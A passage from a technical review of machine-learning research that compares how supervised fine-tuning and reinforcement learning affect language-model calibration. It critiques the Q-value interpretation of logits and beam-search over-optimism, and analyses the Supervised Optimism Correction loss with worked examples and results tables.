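The argument about reward is sound within its limits. The argument about SFT assumes that the model reaches the population optimum, but a model that memorises a small dataset can end up far from it. We therefore need experiments to determine whether SFT calibrates a model in practice.

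Xie, Liu and Yao trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data using SFT, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each question several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers tested the models on seven benchmarks, four with a fixed set of options and three with free answers to mathematics or trivia questions.

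Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared SFT with GRPO on three Qwen3 models. They trained on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, or a set of prompts for the model to classify as safe or unsafe. They also tested each model on a similar benchmark that it had not trained on, such as XSTest for safety. Both studies found much lower ECE after SFT than after GRPO:

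| Source | Model and test | ECE at the start | ECE after SFT | ECE after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie, Liu and Yao | Qwen3-4B, average of seven benchmarks | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.299 | 0.074 | 0.244 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, XSTest (not in training) | 0.155 | 0.068 | 0.135 |

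The averages don't show how far uncalibrated confidence can be from accuracy. Xie, Liu and Yao sorted each model's trivia answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In the fifth-lowest group, the starting model had a confidence of 1.00 but was right only 45% of the time. The SFT model had a confidence of 0.46 and an accuracy of 44%. After GRPO, accuracy was again 44%, but confidence was 0.01.

Much of the conflict with the multiple-choice results comes from the starting models. Huang and colleagues began with base models. Xie, Liu and Yao report that the Qwen3 models had already been through reinforcement learning, and these models were very overconfident before either experiment began. SFT raised the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.023 to 0.071 on GlobalMMLU and lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 0.168 to 0.060 on CommonsenseQA. The two models ended with similar ECEs, though the comparison is rough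 because the tests differ.

For the same reason, neither experiment shows reinforcement learning damaging a calibrated model. GRPO slightly reduced the ECE in every row of the table, and DPO reduced it to 0.117 in the experiment by Xie, Liu and Yao. Both teams attribute these reductions to better accuracy, since the models' confidence remained extreme. The Mistral-7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues is more direct evidence of damage, but it covers only one model family and used DPO rather than reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

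The demonstrations also differed. Huang and colleagues trained on general instructions and then tested the models on exam questions. In the Qwen3 experiments, the demonstrations came from the benchmarks' own training sets, or at least from those of a very similar task. Yaldiz and colleagues applied the SFT loss only to the final decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe". This makes SFT an ordinary classification problem, in which matching the label frequencies is exactly what calibration requires. In a long response, most of the loss comes from tokens that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

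Even so, the result is a little surprising, because five epochs on 500 examples should give a model ample opportunity to memorise them. Yaldiz and colleagues trained only a small add-on to each model, which may have limited memorisation. They also reported the checkpoint that performed best on the test set, which may make the results look better than they are.

For free-form answers, Xie, Liu and Yao asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes", relative to "No", as its confidence. Ordinary SFT does not train this kind of confidence, but their SFT data included the model's correct and incorrect attempts, labelled accordingly. Ordinary demonstrations lack these labels, so the low ECE on mathematics and trivia is evidence for training confidence on correctness labels rather than for ordinary SFT. The four benchmarks with fixed options are a better test of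 ordinary SFT, and the ECE there was also low, between 0.013 and 0.040.

Yaldiz and colleagues' comparison has a different complication, which is that their GRPO models reasoned before answering while their SFT models answered immediately. To test how reasoning affects confidence, the researchers sampled 64 reasoned responses to each question from the starting models. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of these responses, whether or not it was right. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite label, the model switched its decision in at least 92% of cases and still gave the new decision a probability close to 1.

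After a chain of reasoning, the last token mostly restates the conclusion the model has already written. Its probability measures how clearly the preceding text indicates that conclusion, not how likely the conclusion is to be true. A model fine-tuned with SFT on worked solutions would probably have the same problem, so part of the gap between SFT and GRPO in this study comes from the format of the answers, not the loss.

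SFT left the Qwen3 models better calibrated than GRPO did on the same data, and the difference was clearest when all the models gave their decision in the same format. This doesn't rule out SFT making a base model more overconfident.

### Gaps in the evidence

Nearly all of these results concern a single decision or a short answer. None of the studies tests whether a model's confidence in the tokens of a long response is calibrated before and after SFT. For example, none checks whether the solution steps to which a model gives a probability of 0.95 are acceptable 95% of the time.

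The models are also small. The largest model in these experiments whose ECE was measured both before and after SFT has 8 billion parameters. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tests models with up to 14 billion parameters but measures only how well confidence ranks the outputs. Nakkiran and colleagues and Cao and colleagues include models with about 70 billion parameters, but they use instruction-tuned versions that other developers trained. Researchers mostly use open models because these measurements need token probabilities, which commercial services do not always provide.

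## Offline reinforcement learning and the source of over-optimism

Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to explain why a fine-tuned model can favour a wrong solution when it searches for the most probable one. A program that learns the values of actions from a fixed dataset will overestimate some of them, and choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select an overestimated one. They argue that a language model's logits are similar estimates, and that beam search, a common way of generating text, chooses among them in the same way. The statistical reasoning is sound, but logits are not values in the sense the argument requires.

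### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a program can take ten actions, all with a true value of 0. Its estimates of these values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is 1.54 on average. If the program uses the highest estimate as the value of the state, it will usually be too optimistic. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two actions, and would be about 4.4 with 128,000, the size of Llama 3's vocabulary.

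Overestimation doesn't require independent errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound on it for $m$ actions with the same true value. If the errors sum to zero and their mean square is $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and $C = 1$, the bound is 0.33.

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, uses such a maximum in training. When action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, the program moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

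$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Most versions also discount future rewards slightly. Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. If the maximum at $s'$ is too high, $Q(s,a)$ will become too high too. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how the error spreads to the states before $s$.

Overestimating every value by the same amount would do no harm, because the ranking of the actions would stay the same. In practice the errors differ, so the program learns to prefer the wrong states. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a deep network on Atari games and compared its estimates with the rewards it later earned. The estimates were consistently too high in the six games they show, and in the two most extreme cases the scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their solution, double Q-learning, chooses an action with one set of estimates and takes that action's value from another.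 If the errors in the two sets are independent, the second set does not systematically overestimate the value of the chosen action.

One of their examples resembles fine-tuning on a small dataset. They fitted curves to the exact values of a few states. A more flexible curve passed through every point but was less accurate between them, which made the overestimation worse.

### Errors that a fixed dataset cannot correct

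A program that can act will discover many of its overestimates, because when it tries an overvalued action, it earns less than expected and lowers the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot try actions, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The dataset contains only the actions that some earlier policy took, but the program also needs values for actions that nobody tried. It has to extrapolate these values, and the dataset has no results that would correct one that is too high. For example, recordings of careful drivers may show that driving faster saves time, but not what happens on a sharp bend at 150 km/h.

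Conservative Q-learning deals with this by adding a penalty to the usual training error. In one version, the penalty for each state $s$ and recorded action $a_{\text{data}}$ is

$$\alpha \left( \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - Q(s, a_{\text{data}}) \right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it lowers the highest values. The second term raises the value of the recorded action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that the usual training error "anchors" the values of recorded actions, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of untried ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty makes the estimated value of a policy a lower bound on its true value.

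Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never estimates the value of an untried action. It estimates the value of a state using an expectile, a kind of average that can give more weight to errors in one direction. If half of the recorded actions in a state have a value of 0 and half have a value of 1, the ordinary average is 0.5. The 0.9 expectile gives nine times as much weight to values above it as to values below it, so it is 0.9. As the relative weight on higher values increases, the expectile approaches the value of the best recorded action. The program can therefore do better than the average behaviour in the dataset without relying on extrapolated values.

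### Logits as Q-values

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, treat text generation as a form of reinforcement learning that maximises the reward plus the entropy of the policy, so that the policy does not always choose the same action. Leaving out two refinements (a temperature and a reference model), the quantity to maximise in one state is

$$\sum_a \pi(a) \left( Q(a) - \log \pi(a) \right) = V - \text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \text{softmax}(Q)\right), \qquad V = \log \sum_a \exp Q(a)$$

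The KL divergence is lowest when $\pi$ equals the softmax of the Q-values, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)$$

Here $V$ is a "soft" state value, which replaces the weighted average of Q-values in the simplest definition.

A language model calculates its probabilities the same way, with logits in place of Q-values. In the example "The capital of France is", the logits were 4, 2, 1 and 0, so $V$ is log 65.71, or 4.185. For "Paris", $Q - V$ is 4 − 4.185 = −0.185. This is the logarithm of the token's probability, which is 0.831.

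A further condition, the soft Bellman equation, links the Q-values in one context to those in the next:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1})$$

In their analysis of preference training with DPO, Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the logits of any language model are the optimal Q-values for some reward function. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to SFT and call the logits an "implicit Q-function".

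### Beam search as the maximum

The simplest way to generate a response is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. This can miss a more probable response. If the first token has a probability of 0.6 but its best continuation has only 0.3, the full response has a probability of 0.18, while a first token with a probability of 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9 would give 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial responses, for example five. At each step it extends all of them and keeps the five with the highest total log-probability.

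Zhang and colleagues rewrite this total using Q-values. Each log-probability is $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, and regrouping the terms gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = Q(s_T, a_T) - V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_{t+1}) \right)$$

By the Bellman equation, each term in the last sum is the reward for one intermediate step. Zhang and colleagues assume that these rewards are zero, so the total is just

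$$Q(s_T, a_T) - V(s_0)$$

All candidates answer the same prompt, so they share the same $V(s_0)$, and beam search ranks them by the Q-value of their latest token. Keeping the top five is then similar to taking the maximum in Q-learning. If fine-tuning has left some Q-values too high in contexts that the demonstrations barely cover, the search will tend to select the candidates with those values. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this with an extra loss term that raises $V$ in the demonstrated contexts.

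### Where the analogy fails

Likelihood training does not determine $V$. Adding 10 to all four logits in the French example raises $V$ to 14.185 and the Q-value of "Paris" to 14, but leaves the loss at 0.185. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such a shift changes the Q-values and rewards but not the policy. This is harmless in DPO because all these reward functions imply the same preferences, but it means a single logit after SFT cannot be "too high" in any absolute sense.

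The overall level of the logits may still carry some information. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) measured this level, as $-V$, for a model playing the puzzle game Sokoban. On the tokens that specified moves, it had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the reward varied between attempts, but on the reasoning tokens it had no detectable correlation. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, track related quantities during generation and report that "energy spills" correlate with factual errors. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) trains the level deliberately. These results do not show that ordinary SFT turns $V$ into an estimate of future reward.

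SFT also does nothing to make the intermediate rewards zero. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that any logits satisfy the soft Bellman equation if the reward for each intermediate step is defined as $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})$, which can take any value. Suppose that after "Paris" the only possible tokens are a full stop with a logit of 3 and a comma with a logit of 1, so that $V$ is 3.127. The log-probability of "Paris" followed by a full stop is −0.185 − 0.127 = −0.312, but the shortened formula gives 3 − 4.185 = −1.185. The difference, 0.873, is the implied reward for "Paris", which the formula assumes to be zero.

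Adding 0.873 to both logits after "Paris" would make the formula correct without changing any probability. This kind of repair works for any language model, because each context can be reached in only one way, but it also makes the formula uninformative. If we set $V(s_0)$ to 0, the Q-value of the latest token after the repair is the total log-probability of the response so far. The claim that beam search selects responses with overestimated Q-values then means only that it selects responses whose probability is too high, which may well be true but can be stated without Q-values.

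The logits of fine-tuned models are not soft Q-values for correctness. Under the objective above, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as Blondel and colleagues explain. With a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, every correct response would be only 2.72 times as probable as any wrong one, including a string of random tokens, and fine-tuned models behave nothing like this. At the population optimum of the NLL, the reward that a model implies for a response is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how often experts write that response. This reward measures how typical the response is, so it can be fairly high for a common mistake.

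SFT also does not use bootstrapping. In Q-learning, an overestimate becomes part of the next training target and spreads to earlier contexts. In SFT, the target is always the demonstrated token, whatever the model currently predicts. Even when SFT is rewritten as reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the demonstration, the model's own estimates do not become targets. Overestimates therefore cannot spread this way, and the maximum is applied only when someone runs a search with the finished model.

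A closer link between the two fields also makes the diagnosis less convincing. The penalty in conservative Q-learning is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q-values, minus the Q-value of the recorded action. If the Q-values are treated as logits, this is exactly the NLL of the recorded token, so SFT already applies the conservative penalty in every demonstrated context. SFT lacks the other part of the loss, which ties the values to rewards. Without that part, nothing stops the logits from growing as the model memorises the demonstrations.

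SFT therefore very strongly lowers the probability of untried tokens in the contexts it covers. The contexts that follow an untried token are a harder problem. Kumar and colleagues make a similar distinction in offline reinforcement learning, where training involves unfamiliar actions but only familiar states, and the policy may encounter unfamiliar states once deployed.

### Selection among poorly supported continuations

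The statistical part of the argument still holds despite these objections, because it doesn't depend on rewards or a Bellman equation. Suppose beam search compares ten solutions of equal length. The demonstrations cover one of them well, and the model correctly gives it a log-probability of −9. The other nine are poorly covered. Experts would write each of them with a log-probability of −10, but the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the nine estimates averages about −8.5, and at least one is above −9 with a probability of 79%. The search will therefore usually select a solution that experts are less likely to write and whose probability the model overestimates. A wider beam can make this worse by adding more candidates with uncertain scores.

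This problem is a form of miscalibration. In the example with ten actions, each estimate was right on average, but an action with an estimate of 1.54 still had a true value of 0. Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate would introduce no bias if the estimates were calibrated even after comparing all the candidates, so that the chosen one was on average as good as its estimate. This is a stricter condition than a low ECE, which is an average over ordinary test questions. A search for high scores can find the few contexts where the model is badly overconfident, even if it is well calibrated elsewhere.

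Zhang and colleagues do not test this directly. They report how many problems the models solve, not whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy, and they do not measure how well the demonstrations cover the contexts that the search reaches.

### Length bias and other faults of beam search

Their main evidence of over-optimism is that beam search often solves fewer problems than greedy decoding. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B with a beam width of five. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

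| Training | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, beam | MATH-500, greedy | MATH-500, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.3 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 8.8 |
| SFT on about 10,300 solutions | 87.3 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 41.4 |
| SFT on about 2,800 difficult problems | 84.0 | 79.9 | 47.2 | 41.0 |

The base model already has the problem, so SFT cannot be its only cause. In three of the four comparisons, SFT narrowed the gap between greedy decoding and beam search. The smallest base model, Qwen2-1.5B, scored higher on GSM8K with beam search (56.1%) than with greedy decoding (48.7%). Zhang and colleagues also attribute the larger base models' poor results to inaccurate Q-values, but beam search has other faults that could produce the same pattern.

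The best-known bias is towards short outputs, because the total probability shrinks with every token. A response of five tokens with a probability of 0.85 each has a total probability of 0.44, while one of twenty tokens with 0.95 each has only 0.36. The shorter response ranks higher even though each of its tokens is less probable.

Researchers in machine translation distinguish search errors, where the search misses the output that the model scores highest, from model errors, where the model scores a worse translation above a better one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed an exact search that always finds the highest-scoring output, and applied it to a standard English-German test set. For more than half of the sentences, the model's highest-scoring translation was empty. Beam search usually missed the highest-scoring output, even with a beam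 of 100, so it avoided many of the empty translations. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated the search with a minimum translation length and traced the problem to a bias towards shorter translations.

Widening the beam reduces search errors, which exposes more of the model's own errors. In an English-German example from the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), translation quality was highest with a beam width of 10. With wider beams, quality fell and the translations became shorter than the references. Over-optimism would also make quality fall as the beam widens, so this pattern alone cannot show which explanation is right.

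A model can fail in this way while being almost perfectly calibrated. Suppose a sentence has 10,000 equally good translations. The model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among the good ones, so each has a probability of about 0.0001. A translation sampled from the model will be wrong only one time in a thousand. But the empty translation is the most probable single output, about ten times as probable as any good one. The failure comes mainly from searching for the most probable exact wording when the probability of a good answer is spread over many wordings.

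Length bias can also favour long outputs. Rafailov and colleagues used beam search with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained by DPO to summarise Reddit posts. A beam of five raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summary by 10–15%. With wider beams the summaries became much longer and worse, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as a sign that the search exploited errors in the learned reward. This result fits the selection argument better than a bias towards short outputs does, although DPO trains on preferences and may fail differently from SFT.

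It is hard to tell which fault caused the poor results in mathematics. The beam search algorithm that Zhang and colleagues describe sums log-probabilities without adjusting for length, and they do not report how long the outputs were or how many ended without an answer. The model solves 54.6% of the problems with greedy decoding but only 8.8% with beam search, and this drop could come from responses that stop too early or repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Comparing complete solutions of similar length would show whether beam search still favours wrong ones, and whether the model is more overconfident in those than in the solutions it finds by greedy decoding.

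## Supervised Optimism Correction

Supervised Optimism Correction (SOC), Zhang and colleagues' remedy for over-optimism, adds one term to the SFT loss. In their largest improvement, it raised the accuracy of beam search on GSM8K from 54.7% to 87.9%. However, the same model trained with plain SFT already scored 87.3% with greedy decoding. The added term also pushes the model to be more confident than the data justify.

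### The added term

The extra term, which Zhang and colleagues call the V loss, is minus the soft state value of each demonstrated context. For one context with demonstrated token $y$, the full loss is

$$L_{\text{SOC}} = -\log p_y - \lambda V, \qquad V = \log \sum_a e^{z_a}$$

where $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. In the French example, the NLL of "Paris" is 0.185 and $V$ is 4.185, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the loss is 0.185 − 0.2 × 4.185 = −0.652. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary SFT. SOC needs no reward model or extra labels, and it doesn't change how the model generates text.

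Zhang and colleagues raise the values in contexts that the demonstrations cover, so that well-supported candidates can compete in beam search. They do not try to find the overestimated values that mislead the search. They also argue that SFT stops improving the model too early, because its gradient fades as the model approaches the target, whereas the V loss keeps raising the logit of the demonstrated token.

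The gradient confirms the second part, with a qualification. The derivative of $V$ with respect to a logit is the token's probability, so a step of gradient descent changes logit $a$ in proportion to

$$y_a - (1 - \lambda)\, p_a$$

where $y_a$ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the others. If the demonstrated token already has a probability of 0.99, ordinary SFT raises its logit by 0.01 times the learning rate. SOC raises it by 0.208 times the learning rate.

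However, the V loss raises every logit in proportion to the token's current probability, regardless of which token the expert wrote. If the model gives the demonstrated token 0.3 and a rival 0.6, the V loss raises the rival's logit twice as much. The NLL outweighs this effect, so the demonstrated token still catches up, but slightly more slowly than under plain SFT. SOC speeds up learning only once the model already prefers the demonstrated token.

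The first part of the reasoning is weaker, because a higher $V$ does not by itself change any probability. Adding 10 to all four logits in the French example lowers the SOC loss by 2 but has no effect on beam search. If SOC helps beam search, it must do so by changing the probabilities.

SOC also weakens the conservative Q-learning penalty that SFT already applies. The NLL is $V - z_y$, whereas the SOC loss is $(1-\lambda)V - z_y$, so SOC pushes the other logits down less strongly.

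### The contraction theorem

Zhang and colleagues support SOC with a theorem about neighbouring contexts in a response. It assumes that $V$ is positive in every context and that the learning rate $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. It states that adding the V loss brings the values of neighbouring contexts closer together, or at least no further apart, after one step of gradient descent:

$$|V'(s_t) - V'(s_{t+1})| \le |V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})|$$

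Here $V'$ is the value after the step. They want the values before and after the step to be close because a mathematics problem gives no reward until the end, so the value should stay the same along the way.

The proof does not support the theorem. It begins by taking the V loss to be $-\log V$. A gradient step would then change $V$ to $V + \alpha/V$, which raises small values more than large ones and multiplies the gap by

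$$\left| 1 - \frac{\alpha}{V(s_t)\,V(s_{t+1})} \right|$$

But $V$ is already a logarithm, and the published loss contains $-V$. With that loss, the same calculation gives $V + \alpha$ in both contexts, so the gap does not change.

Even for $-\log V$, the assumptions are too weak. The factor is at most 1 only if the product of the two values is at least $\alpha/2$. With a learning rate of 1, the step changes values of 0.1 and 0.2 to 10.1 and 5.2, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 4.9. This would rarely matter in practice, since realistic learning rates are much smaller.

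More seriously, the proof leaves out the NLL and treats each $V$ as a number that training adjusts directly, when training actually changes the logits. Suppose two neighbouring contexts have values of 5 and 4, each with two possible tokens, and the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.9 in the first context and 0.5 in the second. If the logits can move freely, one step on the full loss with $\lambda = 0.2$ and a learning rate of 0.1 widens the gap from 1 to about 1.013. In other cases the gap shrinks, but if the theorem were true, it would never grow.

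It is also doubtful that equal values are desirable. In the soft version of reinforcement learning that SOC starts from, a reward of zero at an intermediate step means that $Q(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1})$, and therefore

$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}) = -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gap between the values is the token's NLL, which is zero only if the model gives the token a probability of 1. A model with equal values all along a solution would therefore give every token in it a probability of 1, even where a good writer could have chosen another word.

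### Where the loss pushes the probabilities

The effect of SOC on the next-token distribution follows from its loss, though Zhang and colleagues do not derive it. Suppose training has unlimited demonstrations of one context, with true next-token distribution $q$, and can move each logit freely. The average step on logit $a$ is then proportional to $q_a - (1-\lambda)p_a$.

These steps add up to $\lambda$ over the vocabulary, whereas in ordinary SFT they add up to zero. The logits therefore never stop rising. Strictly speaking, the loss has no population optimum, because it can always fall further. But the probabilities stop changing once all the logits that matter rise at the same rate. If $m$ tokens share the total of $\lambda$ equally, each step is $\lambda/m$, which gives

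$$p_a = \frac{q_a - \lambda/m}{1 - \lambda}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens that good writers use in this context, and each of them must have a true probability above $\lambda/m$. The logit of a rarer token rises too slowly to keep up, so its probability falls towards zero.

In the running example, where the true probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a model trained with $\lambda = 0.2$ settles at about 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The change is larger in contexts where one token dominates. The table shows the probability that the model would give to the more common of two tokens:

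| True probability | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the strength Zhang and colleagues use, a model would become certain of a token even when it comes next only 90% of the time. This effect is the opposite of label smoothing, a common technique that makes training targets less extreme.

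The formula shows the direction of the pressure better than its size, because real logits share weights and fine-tuning usually stops long before the probabilities converge. A network might also raise all its logits together, which would lower the V loss without sharpening the output distribution.

With a single demonstration, SOC and SFT both push the demonstrated token's probability towards 1, but SOC does so much faster. In a two-token context with free logits and a small learning rate, SFT needs about forty times as many steps as SOC to raise the probability from 0.99 to 0.999. SOC therefore speeds up the growth in logits that makes a model overconfident when it memorises its demonstrations. It could improve calibration only where the model was already underconfident.

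### Accuracy with beam search and greedy decoding

Zhang and colleagues tested SOC on three base models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model separately on the two datasets from the previous section, which have about 10,300 and 2,800 examples. They evaluated the models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and an English version of questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam, with $\lambda$ set to 0.2 and a beam width of 5. They tried two prompt formats on each plain SFT model and used the one that scored better for both plain SFT and SOC, which if anything favours plain SFT.

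These are the percentages of problems solved after training on the larger dataset:

| Model | Test | SFT, greedy | SFT, beam | SOC, greedy | SOC, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 64.6 | 69.1 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 26.6 |
| 1.5B | Gaokao | 22.3 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 27.3 |
| 3B | GSM8K | 81.7 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.5 |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 54.4 |
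| 3B | Gaokao | 46.5 | 34.8 | 43.9 | 46.5 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 87.3 | 54.7 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 56.0 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| 7B | Gaokao | 51.9 | 28.6 | 49.1 | 51.4 |

SOC improved beam search in all 18 comparisons, including the nine on the smaller dataset. Half of the gains were below two percentage points. The largest came where beam search had lowered accuracy the most. The 7B model, for example, gained 33.2 points on GSM8K, 19.0 on MATH-500 and 22.8 on the Gaokao questions.

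The more useful comparison is between SOC with beam search and plain SFT with greedy decoding, because a developer who saw the plain 7B model score 54.7% with beam search would use greedy decoding instead. For the 7B model, SOC with beam search scored 0.6 points higher on GSM8K and 4.4 points higher on MATH-500, but 0.5 points lower on the Gaokao questions. Over all 18 comparisons, it did better in ten, worse in seven and equally well in one, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Much of that gain comes from the 1.5B model, for which beam search was usually better than greedy decoding even without SOC. Beam search also needs more computation than greedy decoding.

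The gain on MATH-500, 22 of the 500 problems, is the best evidence that SOC can do more than undo the harm from beam search. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of problems alone, and Zhang and colleagues report only one result per setting, so the gain might not recur in a second training run.

SOC often made greedy decoding worse. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 18 comparisons and rose in five. The 3B model lost the most after training on the smaller dataset:

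| Test | SFT, greedy | SFT, beam | SOC, greedy | SOC, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.3 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.4 |
| MATH-500 | 43.4 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Gaokao | 41.3 | 30.1 | 31.7 | 30.4 |

SOC improved beam search on GSM8K by 22.9 points, but with greedy decoding the SOC model did worse than the plain one on all three tests, and no way of decoding it made up the difference. With free logits, SOC would not change which token is most probable, so greedy decoding would stay the same. The lower greedy scores show that in a real network the V loss can also change the most probable token.

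Varying the strength of the V loss from 0.1 to 0.3 made little difference. For the 7B model trained on the larger dataset, average accuracy with beam search was 66.7%, 66.6% and 65.7% at strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 41.6% for plain SFT. The 3B model's accuracy varied by only 0.3 points. In Zhang and colleagues' results, 0.2 was best only for the 7B model on the smaller dataset, although they write that it was best for every model and dataset. For that model and dataset, the average gain over plain SFT was 1.6 points at 0.2 and zero at 0.1.

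Supervised Optimism Correction also tests the 7B model on GSM8K and MATH-500 at different beam widths. SOC outperformed both the base model and plain SFT at every width plotted. The improvement therefore probably doesn't depend on a lucky choice of width, though these results don't show why beam search improves.

None of these experiments measures calibration. They show that SOC changes which solutions beam search selects, but not that it makes the model's confidence in those solutions more reliable.

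### Sharper probabilities and length bias

SOC could repair beam search even if over-optimism did not cause the failure. In the previous section's example of length bias, beam search ranked five tokens at 0.85 each (0.44 in total) above twenty at 0.95 each (0.36). If each token has just one alternative and SOC with $\lambda = 0.2$ has converged, 0.85 rises to 0.94 and 0.95 rises to 1, which brings the totals to 0.72 and 1. Beam search now ranks the longer response first because sharpening has removed most of the penalty for each extra token.

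This kind of change can matter in machine translation. *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) studies models trained with label smoothing, which takes a little probability away from each likely token. At the usual strength, each token in a translation loses about 0.105 in log-probability, so longer translations lose more. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) had already identified this effect as one of two reasons empty translations score so well.

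Liang and colleagues undid the smoothing when generating text. They subtracted a small constant from every token's probability, replaced negative results with zero, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. This is the same operation as the SOC formula, but applied after training. It doesn't affect greedy decoding, because the ranking of the tokens stays the same. With a beam of 200, however, English-German quality rose from 37.2 to 39.3 BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with reference translations. With a beam of 4, it rose by only 0.2 or 0.3 for most settings.

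They also measured calibration, by adding up the model's probabilities for the 200 translations that beam search found and comparing the total with how often the reference translation was among them:

| English-German model | Total probability | Reference among the 200 | BLEU, beam of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, no correction | 0.031 | 0.136 | 37.2 |
| Moderate correction | 0.121 | 0.134 | 39.0 |
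| Strongest correction | 0.179 | 0.133 | 39.3 |

Without the correction, the model was badly underconfident. The moderate correction brought it close to calibration, and the strongest made it overconfident, yet beam search results kept improving. Better beam search results therefore do not show that calibration has improved. This caution applies especially to SOC, because Zhang and colleagues do not report using label smoothing, so their models may not have been underconfident in the first place.

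Two controls that need little compute would help separate the explanations. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, found that correcting the preference for short translations almost eliminated the harm from wide beams, and that a fixed reward for each word worked well. If such a reward fixed beam search for the plain 7B model, there would be little need to retrain it with SOC. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 would test whether sharpening the model's distribution is enough. Zhang and colleagues report neither comparison.

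### Later work on beam search

No independent test of the SOC loss appears to have been published by December 2026. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) cites the method and studies the same statistical problem, but it changes how the search scores its candidates rather than the training loss.

In their model, one of $n$ candidates is right and has a true quality $\Delta$ above the others, and the score of each candidate has random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of the wrong candidates gets a bonus from selection of roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log(n-1)}$. The bonus exceeds the true advantage once there are more than

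$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

candidates. If the advantage equals the noise, this limit is below three. If the advantage is 2.33 times the noise, it is about 16. A better scorer is therefore worth far more than a wider beam.

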